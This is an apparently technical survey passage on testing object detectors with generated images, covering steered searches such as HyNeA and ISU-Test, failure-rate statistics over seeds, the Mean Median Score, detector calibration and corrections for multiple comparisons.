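A steered search uses the detector's results so far to choose what to generate next, whereas a fixed plan sets every combination in advance. If a detector's confidence in a purple coupe is 0.9 at most angles but 0.6 at −75 degrees, the search can try more angles nearby and may reach the failure at −80. This only works if the detector's confidence drops near the failure. FCOS labelled the coupe correctly in all 16 images at −70 degrees, so recording only whether each label was right would not have shown that a failure was near.

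### HyNeA: retraining part of the generator for each image

A search can also change the image directly, without a list of attributes, as Weissl and colleagues do with HyNeA (HyperNet Adaptation). Like ControlNet, HyNeA attaches a trainable copy of some layers to a frozen diffusion model. But it trains this copy, the HyperNet, anew for each test image, using the detector's outputs instead of pairs of control inputs and images.

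For a road scene, the procedure is:

1. The diffusion model generates a street from random noise, a map of the scene's layout and a prompt that names the class of object to test.
2. YOLOv8, the tested detector, processes the image. The team continues only if the requested class is the top label of at least one of the five most confident detections.
3. A few trainable layers convert the detector's class scores into an input for the HyperNet.
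4. The diffusion model generates the image again with the HyperNet's corrections, and the detector processes the new version.
5. The program computes a loss, works out how each HyperNet weight affects it, and adjusts the weights slightly.

The last two steps repeat until the detector's answer changes, for up to 2,500 rounds. The loss is

L = ‖A − B‖ + (1/5) Σ CE(s_d, t)

A is the first image and B the current one. ‖A − B‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel differences, so it penalises large changes to the picture. The sum runs over the five most confident detections. For each detection d, s_d is its list of class scores and t is the wrong answer that the search is aiming for. CE is the cross-entropy:

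CE(s, t) = −s_t + log Σ_c exp(s_c)

Suppose there are only two classes, and a detection scores 4 for "car" and 0 for "truck". If the target is "truck", the cross-entropy is about 4.02, and it falls to about 0.02 if the scores swap. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the detections towards the wrong label while keeping the picture similar.

Weissl and his co-authors use only five detections because a detector can propose thousands of boxes, and each would have almost no influence on an average over all of them. The loss doesn't include box positions, so the search looks for wrong labels rather than badly placed boxes. The search needs access to the internal calculations of both the detector and the generator, so a tester could not use it on a detector that a supplier offers only as an online service.

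### HyNeA's results on road scenes

The team used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 retrained on road scenes to generate 50 test cases, ten for each of five classes. For comparison, they made another 50 with GIFTbench, which repeatedly recombines and alters the noise inside the same generator and keeps the variants that bring the detector closest to failing. They had to adapt GIFTbench because it was not designed for object detection. A third method, Mimicry, had no suitable generator for road scenes.

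| Average per test case | HyNeA | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Structural similarity to the first image (1 = identical) | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Runs of the detector | 5.7 | 232 |
| Time | 113 s | 175 s |

HyNeA changed the detector's answer in all 50 cases. GIFTbench's success rate has a standard deviation of 0.45, as expected if it succeeded completely in 36 cases and failed completely in 14. HyNeA needed about one-fortieth as many detector runs as GIFTbench but took only about a third less time, because each of its rounds has to backpropagate the loss through the whole generation process.

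However, the misclassification rate only compares the detector's label with its label for the first image. If the generator turned a bus into a lorry and the detector correctly labelled it a lorry, that would count as a failure.

Weissl and his co-authors asked people to check for such changes, but only in pictures of ImageNet classes such as sharks and pizza. The 20 people who gave valid responses judged that the original object was still present in 79 per cent of HyNeA's images, compared with 46 per cent for GIFTbench and 29 per cent for Mimicry. They rated the realism of HyNeA's images at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 and 0.39 for the other two methods. Agreement between the raters was only fair.

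If the road scenes kept their objects equally often, about 39 of the 50 failures would be genuine. The share could be lower because the team used larger training steps for the road scenes, and larger steps made images less realistic in their tests on ImageNet classes. But the two generators' step sizes are not directly comparable, so only checking the road images would settle this.

### AUTHENTICATION: searching for difficult surroundings

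HyNeA can change any part of the picture, including the object, whereas AUTHENTICATION keeps the object fixed, as SCROD does when it adds a background. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, cut out a white car with SAM and used Stable Diffusion to generate new surroundings from prompts that mention fog, snow, glare or autumn leaves. They did the same with a lorry and a drone.

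During generation, they adjust the noise ε so that the detector does worse:

ε′ = ε + α · (∂L/∂z) · (∂z/∂ε)

L is the detector's loss, which covers both labels and box positions, and z is the unfinished image. The two derivatives together show how a small change in the noise would affect the loss. The step size α sets how far to move in the direction that increases the loss.

Zarei and his co-authors report that 6.58 per cent of the generated images caused a failure, such as a missed car, a wrong label or a detection of something that wasn't there. They don't say how many images they used to calculate this rate, but they mention 76 generated car images in the next paragraph. Five out of 76 is 6.58 per cent, and no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to the same value, so the rate could well be based on five failures. In that case, the true rate could be from about 3 to 15 per cent.

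The other numbers in the paper don't fit this explanation. The team wrote captions for 81 car images and 11 lorry images that caused failures, and 81 failures can't come from 76 images. If these 92 images were 6.58 per cent of the total, the team would have generated about 1,400. They also don't report how often the detector failed with ordinary, unguided backgrounds. A failure rate of 6.58 per cent would be a success if the unguided rate were 1 per cent, but not if it were 6 per cent.

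Images that caused failures often had low contrast, fog or autumn leaves, which suggests conditions to test. Images with high contrast and bright green leaves tended not to cause failures. The team also tried to explain the failures automatically by giving GPT-4o, a model that can describe images, a heat map of the areas that influenced the detector. This was less useful, as only 17 per cent of the captions for car images without a failure correctly described no failure.

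### Search guided by a person or by evolution

Neither gradient method produces a reliable description of what the failing images have in common. AdaVision, introduced in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), avoids this problem by having a person guide a search through existing photographs. It searches LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images from the web. The user enters a description such as "stop sign", CLIP finds matching pictures, and the user marks some of the tested model's answers as right or wrong. The next search combines the description with up to three earlier pictures, preferably failures, so it returns more pictures like them. The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics, such as conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see.

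In a study with 40 users, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs. An image counted as a failure only if the detector found none of the bicycles or signs in it. In 15 minutes with a tool that adapted to their answers, these users found close to twice as many failures as in a round without adaptation. They discovered, for example, that the detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. Across all tasks, 28 of the 40 users found at least one topic with eight or ten failures, compared with 16 in the round without adaptation.

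An evolutionary search can also produce describable failures if it changes a list of attributes. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl et al., 2026) applies this idea to rendered pictures of a car's interior. It tests vision-language models, which answer questions about an image, but the same search could test an object detector.

Their method, ISU-Test, starts with random scenes. Each scene is a list of settings, such as whether the driver wears a seat belt, where a suitcase lies and how bright the light is. The tested model answers questions about the scene and gets a score:

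score = sum of the weights of all correct answers

Important questions, such as whether the seat belt is fastened, have a weight of 0.10 and minor ones have a weight of 0.05, and all the weights add up to 1. ISU-Test keeps the scenes with low scores and makes new ones from them by changing single settings or combining the settings of two scenes. It also favours scenes that differ from earlier ones, so that the search doesn't keep returning the same failure.

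Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, made at least one mistake in 60.0 per cent of the scenes from this search and in 38.2 per cent of random scenes. Serious failures, with a score of 0.8 or lower, were about ten times as common in the searched scenes (15.2 per cent) as in the random ones (1.5 per cent). Sorokin and his co-authors also recreated 53 scenes in a real car, where a BMW prototype gave matching results on 89 per cent of the questions.

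The search found a greater variety of failures than random scenes did, but only on some tasks. The team sorted Gemini's failures into groups of similar scenes. Both methods covered all the groups when Gemini answered questions, but when it had to describe the scene freely, the search covered 86 per cent of the groups and random scenes only 24 per cent.

SCROD and BEV2EGO also build scenes from lists of settings, so an evolutionary search would fit them well. It would probably work better for angle, size and position than for colour. A car turned by 40 degrees looks much like one turned by 50, so a weakness at one angle is a reasonable hint of a weakness at the next, but a failure on orange cars is little help in predicting failures on blue ones.

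### Why steering gives no failure rate

Gemini's 38.2 per cent estimates how often the model makes a mistake across the whole list of rendered scenes. The 60.0 per cent depends both on the model and on how well and how long the search ran. Similarly, HyNeA's 50 failures in 50 attempts show that a failing version of each image exists and that the search can find it, but not that YOLOv8 fails on every street.

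*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, and notes that the probability matters for approving a system. Search methods designed only to find failures tend to converge on a single one, such as the most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). A developer who fixes that failure may not know about others.

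A tester can sometimes correct for the steering with importance sampling, which gives each result a weight:

weight = how often the scene occurs in use ÷ how often the search chose it

Suppose 2 per cent of cars in traffic are brown, but the search has learned to make half of its cars brown. Each brown car gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and each other car gets 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. If the detector misses 40 per cent of the brown cars and 5 per cent of the others, it misses 22.5 per cent of the generated cars. The weighted estimate is 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 1.96 = 5.7 per cent, which is the correct rate for this traffic.

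Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) combine such weights with a steered search in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They tested a neural network that detects runways in simulated images, varying the aircraft's distance and angle of approach. A second, much faster model learns from the results to predict where the detector fails. The search then tests points where this prediction is uncertain, where it changes from success to failure, and where failures are both predicted and likely to occur in flight. Finally, the fast model estimates the overall failure probability. In their experiments, this took far fewer runs than ordinary random sampling.

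The correction requires the tester to know how often each scene occurs in use and how likely the search was to choose it. HyNeA and ISU-Test don't provide these probabilities. The runway test also had only two attributes, and its fast model relies on similar settings giving similar results. A street scene has many more attributes, and such a model could easily miss an error limited to one 10-degree step.

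Even a search that chooses only the attributes and picks seeds at random can exaggerate the failure rates of some subgroups. Suppose a detector fails on 20 per cent of the images in each of 1,000 subgroups, and the search tries four seeds for each. The chance that all four images fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, so this will probably happen in one or two subgroups. The search would rank these as the worst, although they are no harder than the rest.

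Steering can also expose faults in the generator instead of the detector. Weissl and his co-authors argue that this happens in GIFTbench because its repeated changes push the noise outside the range that the generator learned to handle, and nothing in the search penalises a broken image. They estimate that after nine rounds, the average number in the road test, more than half of the noise patterns would be outside that range. GIFTbench competes with their own method, HyNeA, which has a similar weakness. HyNeA's loss penalises changes to pixels but not unrealistic objects, so a small but impossible change to a car incurs little penalty.

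### From one failing image to a subgroup

A tester can still use a steered search to decide where to look for systematic errors. To find out whether a failing image belongs to a systematic error, the tester has to describe the image, generate new images from the description without steering, and count the detector's failures.

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) automated these steps for image classifiers. For example, they generated pictures of flies and looked for ones that a ResNet-50 classifier mistook for bees. A captioning model described these pictures, with details such as a blurred background and a yellow flower. The team then generated new pictures from the caption, tested its sentences one at a time, and removed unnecessary adjectives, which reduced the description to a fly on a flower.

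The classifier mistook 0.0014 per cent of the flies for bees with the plain prompt and 0.72 per cent with the flower added, about 500 times as often. The team generated images until they had 20 such mistakes, which at these rates takes about 1.4 million images with the plain prompt but only 2,800 with the flower. The flower clearly makes mistakes more likely, but the classifier does not consistently fail on this subgroup. It still classified more than 95 per cent of the flies on flowers correctly.

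A description of a failure must be tested on images that the search has not already found. To test AdaVision's topics for an image classifier, Gao and colleagues labelled 50 matching photographs per topic that the users had not seen. The classifier failed on 28 per cent of these on average, compared with 1.3 per cent for plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". The researchers also tested descriptions from an automatic method that groups a classifier's errors. One described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom. The classifier failed on only 10 per cent of new photographs that matched it, so a description can fit the failing images and still leave out what caused the failures.

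When an object detector fails on an image of a car, the tester can enter the car's type, colour, angle, size, occlusion and background into SCROD or BEV2EGO to generate new images with the same attributes. If the detector also fails on most of these, it probably has trouble with that combination of attributes. If it finds the car in nearly all of them, the original failure probably depended on a detail that the attributes don't capture, or on a flaw in that one image.

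Zarei and his co-authors changed the car's colour in a failing image to red and to blue, and the detector still failed, which suggests that the white paint was not essential. But they edited the same picture and kept its background, so the test doesn't show whether other foggy or autumn scenes would cause the failure too. Generating sixteen new scenes with SCROD would take about 13 minutes on an A100, roughly seven times as long as HyNeA took on average to find a failure.

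## How many seeds show that an error is systematic?

Testing a failure on 16 new scenes gives a count, such as 15 failures in 16 pictures. To judge whether that count shows a systematic error, the tester needs to know what qualifies as a failure, how far off a count from so few pictures can be, and how many other combinations showed no error before this one was found.

### Risk on a subgroup

Metzen and colleagues start from the risk of a model f on a subgroup z, which is its average loss over all the images x in that subgroup:

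R_f(z) = average of L(f(x), y) over the images in z

Here y is the right answer and L is the loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Some mistakes are unavoidable, so they subtract a baseline risk R_B(z), the loss of an ideal model that knows exactly how likely each answer is for each image:

R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z)

Suppose a detector misses 60 per cent of the cars in thick fog, and 40 per cent of the cars there are so completely hidden that no detector could find them. The avoidable risk is 20 percentage points. If it also misses 30 per cent of a subgroup of cars in clear weather, where every car is easy to see, the avoidable risk there is 30 points. The clear-weather error is worse, although the detector misses a smaller share of those cars.

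Nobody can calculate R_B for generated images, because that would require the exact probability of every possible answer for every picture. Metzen and his co-authors therefore test only attributes that leave the right answer clear, and treat R_B as zero. This is reasonable for a single car of moderate size but less safe for BEV2EGO, where one car can hide most of another and the resolution can fall to a quarter. A high error rate there may only mean that too little of the car was visible.

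A second detector can help show that errors are avoidable, since the unavoidable risk can't be higher than the error rate of the best detector on the same pictures. FCOS labelled the purple coupe a suitcase in all 16 pictures, but the improved Faster R-CNN made no errors on them, so FCOS's failures were avoidable.

The subgroup contains endlessly many possible images, so the tester estimates R_f from n seeds:

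R_f(z) ≈ (1/n) Σ L(f(x_j), y)

With a loss of 0 or 1, this estimate is simply the error rate over seeds.

### Counting failures over 16 seeds

Boreiko and colleagues report error rates of this kind in the SCROD tests. With 16 seeds, the rate must be a multiple of 6.25 per cent, but their table of selected errors includes a rate of 4 per cent because some rows leave one attribute open and pool the pictures for all its values. With 11 car colours, for example, there would be 176 pictures, and 7 failures among them would give a rate of about 4 per cent.

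Error rates pooled across colours rest on more pictures but are harder to interpret. In the same row of the table, which covers sports cars of any colour at −50 degrees on a grey background, FCOS has an error rate of 50 per cent. It may fail on half the seeds for every colour, or on every seed for half the colours. Only the second case would include several complete systematic errors, which the pooled rate would hide. A tester could tell the two cases apart by listing the number of errors for each colour.

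The tester also has to decide what to count before looking at the results. The 15 failures on the brown sports car included four different wrong labels and some complete misses, so counting only "boat" would give a lower failure rate. Metzen and colleagues define a separate risk for each wrong label, which helps explain an error. But a tester who searches all 79 wrong labels in COCO for the highest count has 79 chances to find a high count by luck.

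A high error rate on a subgroup also has to be compared with the model's average, because Metzen and his co-authors call an error systematic only if the model does considerably worse on the subgroup than on the domain as a whole. In SCROD's tests with plain backgrounds, the average error rate across all subgroups was 7 per cent for YOLOv5x6 but 59 per cent for YOLOv5n, a much smaller model. Ten failures in 16 would therefore be about average for YOLOv5n but far above average for YOLOv5x6.

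### The Mean Median Score

For BEV2EGO, Boreiko and colleagues replaced the error rate with the Mean Median Score (MMS), which uses the detector's confidence instead of a verdict of right or wrong:

MMS = (1/n_t) Σ_i [1 − median_j ( max_k p(car | x_j, γ_i, b_k) )]

For the picture x_j, made with seed j, the evaluator keeps only the predicted boxes b_k whose IoU with the true box is at least the threshold γ_i. It takes the highest confidence for "car" among these boxes, or 0 if no box is left. It then takes the median of these values over all nine seeds and subtracts it from 1. It repeats this for n_t = 10 IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, and averages the ten results. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means that the detector typically gives no usable "car" box.

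Suppose a detector finds the car in every picture with a confidence of 0.9, but draws the box loosely, with an IoU of 0.72. The box passes the five IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70, which contribute 0.1 each, and fails the other five, which contribute 1 each, so the MMS is 0.55. At the 0.50 threshold alone it would be 0.10. A middling MMS can therefore come from loose boxes or from missed cars, and the difference matters when a vehicle has to brake.

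Boreiko and his co-authors report both versions, but they used only the threshold of 0.50 to search for the errors they show. They average over the thresholds with a mean because they want outliers at 0.50, the threshold most relevant in practice, to dominate the score. This works for complete misses, since a car with no box at 0.50 has none at any higher threshold and so scores 1 at all ten. But a good result at 0.50 counts for only a tenth of the average.

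### What the median does to nine seeds

Boreiko and his co-authors use the median over seeds because it is robust to outliers. If the generator spoils one or two of the nine pictures, the median hardly changes. The price is that the score depends heavily on whether the number of failures is just above or just below half. Here are two scenes, both with four complete misses:

| Confidences over nine seeds | Pictures below 0.5 | 1 − median | 1 − mean |
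|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.10, 0.05, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 of 9 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 of 9 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

In the upper row, the fifth-highest confidence is 0.05, so the median-based score is 0.95, close to the worst possible, although the detector found the car easily in three pictures. In the lower row, the fifth-highest confidence is 0.85. The resulting score of 0.15 looks harmless, although the detector missed the car completely in 44 per cent of the pictures. If its confidence in one of the five good pictures fell to 0.14 or less, the score would rise to at least 0.86, and to 1 if it did not detect the car at all in that picture.

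The two misses that separate the rows in the table therefore determine whether a scene tops the list of errors or is never looked at again.

Besides limiting the effect of outliers, the median separates consistent failures from scattered ones. For example, one detector might miss the car on a random 30 per cent of seeds in every scene, while another misses it on every seed in 20 per cent of the scenes and never in the rest. Both give a confidence of 0.9 whenever they find the car. Averaged over many scenes, the MMS at one threshold is about 0.19 for the first detector and 0.28 for the second, so the detector with real systematic errors gets the worse score even though it misses fewer cars. Using a mean over seeds instead would reverse the order, giving 0.37 and 0.28.

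A tester can have both advantages by publishing the nine confidences, or at least the number of failures next to the MMS. In the table above, "4 of 9" would have been enough to prompt a further check.

### Why confidences are hard to compare between detectors

A detector is calibrated if its confidences match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Detectors differ a lot in calibration. *MOCAE* (Oksuz, Kuzucu and colleagues, 2023) compared three detectors that each found about 83 per cent of the objects in COCO images at an IoU of 0.5. Their calibration errors, measured against the overlap of each box, were 36.5, 5.0 and 11.2 percentage points. The most overconfident detector, RS R-CNN, gave far higher confidences than the others on the same images, and it supplied about 97 per cent of the final detections when the three sets of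 boxes were merged without correction.

The causes lie in how the detectors work. Some multiply the class score by a box-quality score, which lowers the result. Others differ in their loss function or training time.

Calibration affects the MMS. Suppose two detectors draw a good box around the car in all nine pictures, one with a confidence of 0.95 and the other with 0.60. At a threshold of 0.50, their scores are 0.05 and 0.40. But if the second detector gives its false alarms a confidence of only 0.2, a cut-off of 0.4 makes it just as useful as the first. The MMS also ignores false alarms, so a detector could improve its score by raising all its confidences. Metzen and colleagues note that most losses depend on calibration. MMS values of different detectors are therefore hard to compare, though this is an inference from their remark and the formula, and no experiment cited here measures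 the size of the effect.

Overconfidence could affect the ranking of detectors. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reports that a Faster R-CNN was consistently overconfident about pedestrians in COCO, increasingly so towards the edges of the image. If the improved version of Faster R-CNN is similarly overconfident about cars, that would explain part of its lead over YOLOv5x6 in the BEV2EGO test (0.11 against 0.32 at a threshold of 0.50).

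The problem is much smaller within one detector, and using the median helps. Recalibration usually replaces each confidence c with g(c), where g never decreases. The median of nine recalibrated values is therefore g applied to the old median, so scenes keep their order at any single IoU threshold, whereas ranking them by the mean could change it. This may not hold if the detector's calibration depends on position, because g then differs between the centre and the edge of the image.

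Switching back to error rates solves only part of the problem. Metzen and colleagues point out that a classifier's risk doesn't depend on calibration when the loss is 0 or 1, since only the top label counts. A detector also needs a confidence cut-off, below which a box doesn't count, so its error rate still depends on calibration. *Beyond Classification* (2023) lists this cut-off and the IoU threshold among the choices that make calibration hard to define for detectors. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues say in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that using one fixed cut-off for all models artificially favours some of them. One of their five detectors had the worst calibration error at a cut-off of 0.30 and the best at 0.70.

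They recommend choosing a cut-off for each detector separately, and measure accuracy with a score that punishes both misses and false alarms:

LRP = (false alarms + misses + sum of localisation errors) / (false alarms + misses + correct boxes)

Each correct box has a localisation error from 0 to 1, and lower scores are better. Suppose that at a cut-off of 0.5, a detector finds 80 of 100 real cars, with ten false alarms and an average localisation error of 0.2. The score is (10 + 20 + 16) / 110 = 0.42. At 0.3 it finds 85 cars with the same average localisation error but produces 30 false alarms, so the score is (30 + 15 + 17) / 130 = 0.48. The tester would choose 0.5 for this detector and choose the other detectors' cut-offs in the same way before counting failures on the generated scenes.

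The alternative is to recalibrate every detector before computing the MMS. Oksuz and colleagues needed only 500 images per detector to recalibrate, but these images have to resemble the test images. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted the correction on one photo collection and applied it to COCO, the calibration error rose slightly, from 12.8 to 14.2 points, whereas a correction fitted on COCO reduced it to 1.3. A correction learned from photographs may therefore not work on generated street images.

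### How far a count can be off

Even with a clear rule for failures, 16 seeds give only an estimate of the true rate, meaning the share of failures over all the seeds the tester could have used. An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, shows which true rates fit the count. Its lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have a chance of only 2.5 per cent, and its upper end follows in the same way from low counts. If all n pictures fail, the lower end is easy to calculate:

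pⁿ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 16 this gives 79 per cent, and for n = 9 it gives 66 per cent.

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 44% | 14–79% |
| 6 of 9 | 67% | 30–93% |
| 9 of 9 | 100% | 66–100% |
| 0 of 16 | 0% | 0–21% |
| 8 of 16 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 15 of 16 | 94% | 70–99.8% |
| 16 of 16 | 100% | 79–100% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27–33% |

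The intervals for 4 and 6 failures out of 9 overlap almost completely, so the two scenes with median-based scores of 0.15 and 0.95 could easily have the same true failure rate. The evidence is stronger for the brown sports car, where 15 failures out of 16 mean that the detector very probably fails on at least 70 per cent of such pictures. A detector that passes all 16 may still fail on one picture in five.

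Metzen and his co-authors used these intervals to check that their prompts covered every subgroup. The tables of detector errors for SCROD and BEV2EGO do not include intervals.

The number of seeds needed depends on the failure rate the tester wants to prove. If every picture fails, six are enough to show that the true rate is above 50 per cent, 36 that it is above 90 per cent, and 368 that it is above 99 per cent. At 50 seconds per picture, generating 368 takes about five hours on an A100. For most purposes this precision is unnecessary, since a developer would want to fix an 80 per cent failure rate as urgently as a 99 per cent one.

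Comparing two detectors takes fewer seeds if both process the same pictures. The tester counts only the pictures on which exactly one detector fails, since the others don't favour either. On the purple coupe, FCOS failed on all 16 pictures and RetinaNet, another torchvision detector, on four, which leaves 12 that only FCOS got wrong. If the detectors were equally good, the chance that one of them would account for all 12 failures is 2 × 0.5¹², or about 0.05 per cent. A handful of pictures is too few even for this test. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), which compares training methods over four matched runs, points out that four unanimous results can't reach the usual 5 per cent level. The chance that four results would all agree by luck is 12.5 per cent.

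### Errors that turn up by luck

The intervals are valid only if the tester picked the subgroup before seeing any results. A search selects the subgroups with the worst counts, and some of these counts are bad only by chance.

Suppose none of BEV2EGO's 1,200 scenes is special, and the detector fails on 20 per cent of the seeds in every one. The chance that at least five of nine pictures fail is then 2.0 per cent, so about 23 scenes will still fail on most of their seeds. The number rises quickly for weaker detectors:

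| True failure rate in every scene | Chance that most of nine seeds fail | Expected among 1,200 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% | 1 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 23 |
| 30% | 9.9% | 119 |
| 40% | 26.7% | 320 |

The worst scenes also look much worse than they are. If the true failure rate is 20 per cent in every scene, at least one scene in 1,200 will almost certainly show six or more failures in nine, a rate of at least 67 per cent. A tester who published a scene with six failures would report an interval of 30 to 93 per cent, which lies entirely above the true rate.

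A correction for multiple comparisons requires stronger evidence for each combination when more combinations are tested. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of a false result by the number of combinations. Suppose the tester wants to show that a detector fails on more than half of the seeds, with the same 2.5 per cent chance of a false result as above. The chance of at least as many failures as observed, if the true failure rate were exactly 50 per cent, has to be below 0.025 when one combination is tested and below 0.025 / 1,200, or about 0.00002, when 1,200 are tested.

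| Combinations searched | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 1,200 (BEV2EGO's scenes) | 16 |
| 12,000 (the same scenes with ten detectors) | 19 |
| 43,890 (one car in BEV2EGO, with its position and height factor fixed) | 21 |

Nine seeds can't meet this standard for any of the 1,200 scenes, even if all nine fail. Sixteen can, but only if all sixteen fail. The number of seeds required grows slowly with the size of the search, so a search 36 times as large needs only five more.

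Holm's method is a little less strict. It sorts the results by how unlikely they are, compares the most unlikely one with the full Bonferroni limit, then relaxes the limit by one comparison at each step until a result fails. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) uses it to study mistakes by a system that recognises AI-generated images. Of seven image properties, strong compression was clearly linked to mistakes, brightness only just passed at 0.048, and the other five showed no effect. Without a correction, testing seven independent properties at the 5 per cent level gives about a 30 per cent chance of finding at least one false link.

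Retesting suspicious scenes with new seeds, without counting the pictures from the search, is usually the better use of computing time. In the example with a true failure rate of 20 per cent, the tester would generate new pictures of each of the 23 suspicious scenes. With nine new seeds per scene, fewer than one of the 23 would, on average, fail on most of them again. A scene with a true failure rate of 90 per cent would almost always do so.

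The correction then has to cover only 23 scenes instead of 1,200. Ten failures in a row would now be enough, but a detector that fails on 90 per cent of seeds fails on all ten only about a third of the time. With 40 fresh seeds, 31 failures meet the same standard, and such a detector fails at least that often in more than 99 per cent of tests. Testing all 23 scenes this way takes 920 pictures, or about 13 hours on an A100.

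Metzen and colleagues also searched with small samples, 16 images per subgroup, and then measured some of the worst subgroups on far larger ones. VGG16 mistook orange minivans for snowplows in 25 per cent of 400 images, and ViT-B/16 did so in 30 per cent of 1,000. Even if the 400 included the original 16, those could have shifted VGG16's rate by at most 4 points. Both errors are therefore well established for generated images, although at rates far below the 50 per cent used in the calculations above.

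The SCROD table requires more caution because Boreiko and his co-authors selected combinations with a high error rate in one detector and a much lower rate in the other two main ones. This selection exaggerates both the high rate and the difference between detectors. Luck is not a plausible explanation for 16 failures against none, but a gap between, say, 50 and 31 per cent could disappear in a retest.

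### What changes from one seed to the next

Adding seeds tests an error only against what the seeds vary. In SCROD, the seeds vary the view of the car when the background is plain, but only the surroundings when the background is generated. A PromptAttack seed changes the whole image, including the vehicle. Boreiko and colleagues write that BEV2EGO's nine seeds cover "non-controlled variation", which probably means the street and not the cars, since the pipeline takes finished cars as its input.

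An interval for the failure rate can be misleading if every picture reuses the same drawing of the object. Suppose Zero-1-to-3 draws the car badly in one attempt out of ten, and the detector always fails on the bad drawings and only on those. Its true failure rate over all drawings is then 10 per cent. A tester who places one drawing on 16 backgrounds has a 10 per cent chance of seeing 16 failures in 16, and would then conclude that the true rate is above 79 per cent. If the tester made a new drawing for each background, 16 failures in 16 would almost never happen.

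Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective number of pictures:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of pictures, m is the number that share one car, and ρ measures how similar the results are for pictures of the same car, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, 16 pictures of one car are worth about two independent ones. Two failures in two give a lower bound of 16 per cent on the true failure rate, instead of the 79 per cent that 16 failures in 16 independent pictures would give.

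A tester can improve this by dividing the pictures among several cars. The times below use 21 seconds for each new view and 5 seconds for each background:

| Cars × backgrounds for each | Time on an A100 | Effective number of pictures at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 101 s | 1.9 |
| 4 × 4 | 164 s | 6.4 |
| 8 × 2 | 248 s | 10.7 |
| 16 × 1 | 416 s | 16 |

Four views with four backgrounds each take about a minute longer than one view with 16 backgrounds, but they are equivalent to more than three times as many independent images if ρ is 0.5. That value is only an assumption, but the four-by-four plan also lets the tester estimate ρ. If all the failures come from one of the four views, the view matters more than the background.

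Adding seeds cannot show whether an error would persist if something that stays fixed in every image were changed, such as the body shape when every sports car comes from one photograph. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* likewise warns that the intervals from its four training runs do not cover other test photographs, places or objects, because all four runs used the same ones.

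## Which errors have been found?

Boreiko and colleagues began with the simplest images SCROD can make, which show a single car on a plain coloured background. For one set of attributes, the very small detector YOLOv5n labelled a sedan as an airplane every time, while three other detectors never mislabelled it.

### Cars on plain backgrounds

The SCROD team tested two versions of YOLOv5 and the three torchvision detectors with the highest COCO scores (the improved Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCOS). They used 11 background colours and generated each car 16 times with Zero-1-to-3. The table gives the error rates they chose to publish, each with the most frequent wrong label. "Any" means the rate pools all values of that attribute.

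| Car | Angle | Background | Shrunk by | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan, any colour | 0° | Blue | 6 | 100% (airplane) | 8% (clock) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sports car, any colour | −50° | Grey | 6 | 70% (airplane) | 50% (kite) | 4% (airplane) | 100% (airplane) | 0% |
| Yellow sports car | 0° | Grey | 2 | 94% (motorcycle) | 31% (motorcycle) | 100% (motorcycle) | 0% | 50% (motorcycle) |
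| Pink smart car | −90° | Any | 2 | 100% (truck) | 100% (train) | 55% (truck) | 19% (kite) | 38% (truck) |
| Black sports car | −90° | Blue | Any | 98% (airplane) | 90% (mouse) | 96% (mouse) | 94% (kite) | 83% (giraffe) |
| Average over all subgroups | | | | 59% | 30% | 17% | 27% | 7% |

YOLOv5n's airplane error did not depend on the sedan's paint, since the rate was 100 per cent across all car colours. The blue background is a more likely cause. Photographs of airplanes often show a small shape against a blue sky, which a sedan shrunk by a factor of 6 on plain blue somewhat resembles. The published table has no rate for the same sedan on another background to test this explanation.

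Faster R-CNN made a similar mistake with sports cars on a grey background. In the paper's example, the error disappears when the team shrinks the picture by a factor of 4 instead of 6 and makes the background black. They changed both settings at once, so either could be responsible.

Boreiko and his co-authors argue that errors confined to one detector can't come from the generator, because the other detectors recognise the same pictures as cars. This argument is convincing for the sedan, but it doesn't work for the black sports car at −90 degrees, on which all five detectors failed at least 83 per cent of the time and gave four different wrong labels. At that angle the picture shows the front or rear of the car, which isn't visible in the side view that Zero-1-to-3 starts from, so the generated image may be causing the errors.

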